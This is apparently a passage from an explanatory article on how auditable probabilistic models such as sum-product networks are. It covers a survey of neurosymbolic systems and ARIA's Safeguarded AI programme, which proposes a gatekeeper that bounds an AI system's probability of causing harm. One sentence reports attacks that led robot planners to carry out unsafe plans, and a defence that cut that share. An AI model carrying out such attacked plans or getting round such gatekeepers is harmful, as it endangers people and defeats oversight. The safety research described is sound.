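The practices that Guo and colleagues describe make little use of exact probability queries. Developers document their training data and report a model's performance for different groups before release. After release, they monitor changes in the inputs and keep records for investigating failures. Audits against standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 check that a company has processes for managing risk, but not that a particular decision was correct.

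The survey found 150 eligible papers on systems that combine neural networks with symbols or rules. It rates designs on verification, traceability and correction. Verification means proving that a property holds for every possible input. Traceability means reconstructing, in terms a person can follow, how the system reached a decision. Correction means changing the system's behaviour without full retraining. The ratings are the researchers' judgements rather than measurements.

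| Design | Example | Verification | Traceability | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network supplies concepts to a readable model | Concept Bottleneck Model | low | high | high |
| Training penalises broken rules | Logic Tensor Networks | medium | medium | low |
| Logic program uses neural predictions | DeepProbLog | medium | high | medium |
| Neural network guides a symbolic solver | AlphaGeometry | high | high | low |
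| Language model draws on a database of facts | GreaseLM | low | high | high |

Probabilistic circuits have no category of their own, although DeepProbLog compiles its logic programs into arithmetic circuits to compute probabilities. Systems like the Concept Bottleneck Model have a low verification rating because of the problem with the test reader. In a system that identifies birds, nobody can prove that the neural network will recognise a red wing in every light, even if the later reasoning is clear.

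An SPN would only partly meet these criteria. Some properties can be verified, but the survey's safety standard requires catastrophic states to be unreachable whatever the distribution of inputs, and an SPN's marginals always depend on a distribution. For traceability, an auditor can log every number in the calculation, but the log is hard to follow if the hidden states have no known meaning.

How to correct a model depends on what is wrong with it. If the valve's failure rate is wrong, someone can change one leaf. But no leaf values in the independent model can give two 1% failure rates and a 0.5% joint rate, because a product node always multiplies the two individual rates. Fixing this requires a new sum node, such as the one in the stress network.

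For large language models, much of the work surveyed puts checks around the model instead of making the model itself auditable. Guo and colleagues report that one method eliminated invented reasoning steps by allowing only steps found in a database of facts, whereas an earlier method had a 33% rate of invented steps. Another method reduced the share of unsafe robot plans carried out under attack from 92% to 2.5%. The database method's guarantee resembles that of an exact query, in that each step must match the database but the database can be wrong.

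### What the ARIA programme asked for

A research programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, illustrates what some safety researchers want from a probability model. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only within agreed limits. The gatekeeper would use a mathematical model of the system's surroundings to bound the probability of harm across infinitely many starting conditions, which no finite set of tests can cover.

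The programme's aims included AI systems that estimate conditional probabilities under such a world model. An SPN does something similar, but Dalrymple did not require exact answers and wrote that exact reasoning "may be intractable". The revised thesis also accepts estimates that are only asymptotically correct (they approach the right value as computation increases), if they incorporate adversarial training. Stronger options are estimates with a known error after a finite amount of computation, and proven upper bounds on the probability of breaking a safety rule.

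A bound can be safer than an exact figure. An engineer who knows only that each of two safeguards fails in 1% of emergencies can conclude that both fail in at most 1%, however the failures are related. That bound is twice the true rate of 0.5%. A model that treats the failures as independent gives an exact answer of 0.01%, which looks far more precise but is 50 times too low.

Dalrymple also wanted world models to go beyond an ordinary SPN by describing how a situation changes over time and allowing for unknowns to which nobody can assign a probability. Credal SPNs address a small part of this by giving weights as ranges. One proposed safety rule limits the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Checking that rule requires knowledge of cause and effect, which a joint distribution of observed variables does not generally determine.

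Suppose 10% of driving situations are dangerous, and a controller brakes in 90% of those and 5% of the others. In dangerous situations, the risk of a crash is 2% with braking and 20% without. In safe ones, it is 0.01% either way. The exact probability of a crash is then 1.3% when the car brakes and 0.24% when it does not. An auditor might conclude that braking causes crashes, although it prevents most of them. If the model records which situations are dangerous, the auditor can compare braking with not braking within each type of situation, but needs causal knowledge to know that this is the right comparison.

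Dalrymple made human auditing a separate requirement. The safety proofs depend on the world model, so teams of people must audit it, and its language must be understandable to them as well as suitable for formal proofs. The thesis warns that the parameters and structure of even a fully transparent model can encode bias in ways that are hard to notice. It also calls for monitoring after deployment to check whether new data still fit the model. These requirements are not specific to SPNs.

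The programme has since moved its effort away from the technical area that included estimating conditional probabilities, and towards a broader set of tools for modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that rapid progress in general AI had made investing in specialised AI systems less useful. Nora Ammann is now programme director, and version 2.0 of the thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, has replaced Dalrymple's. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes a shift towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics.
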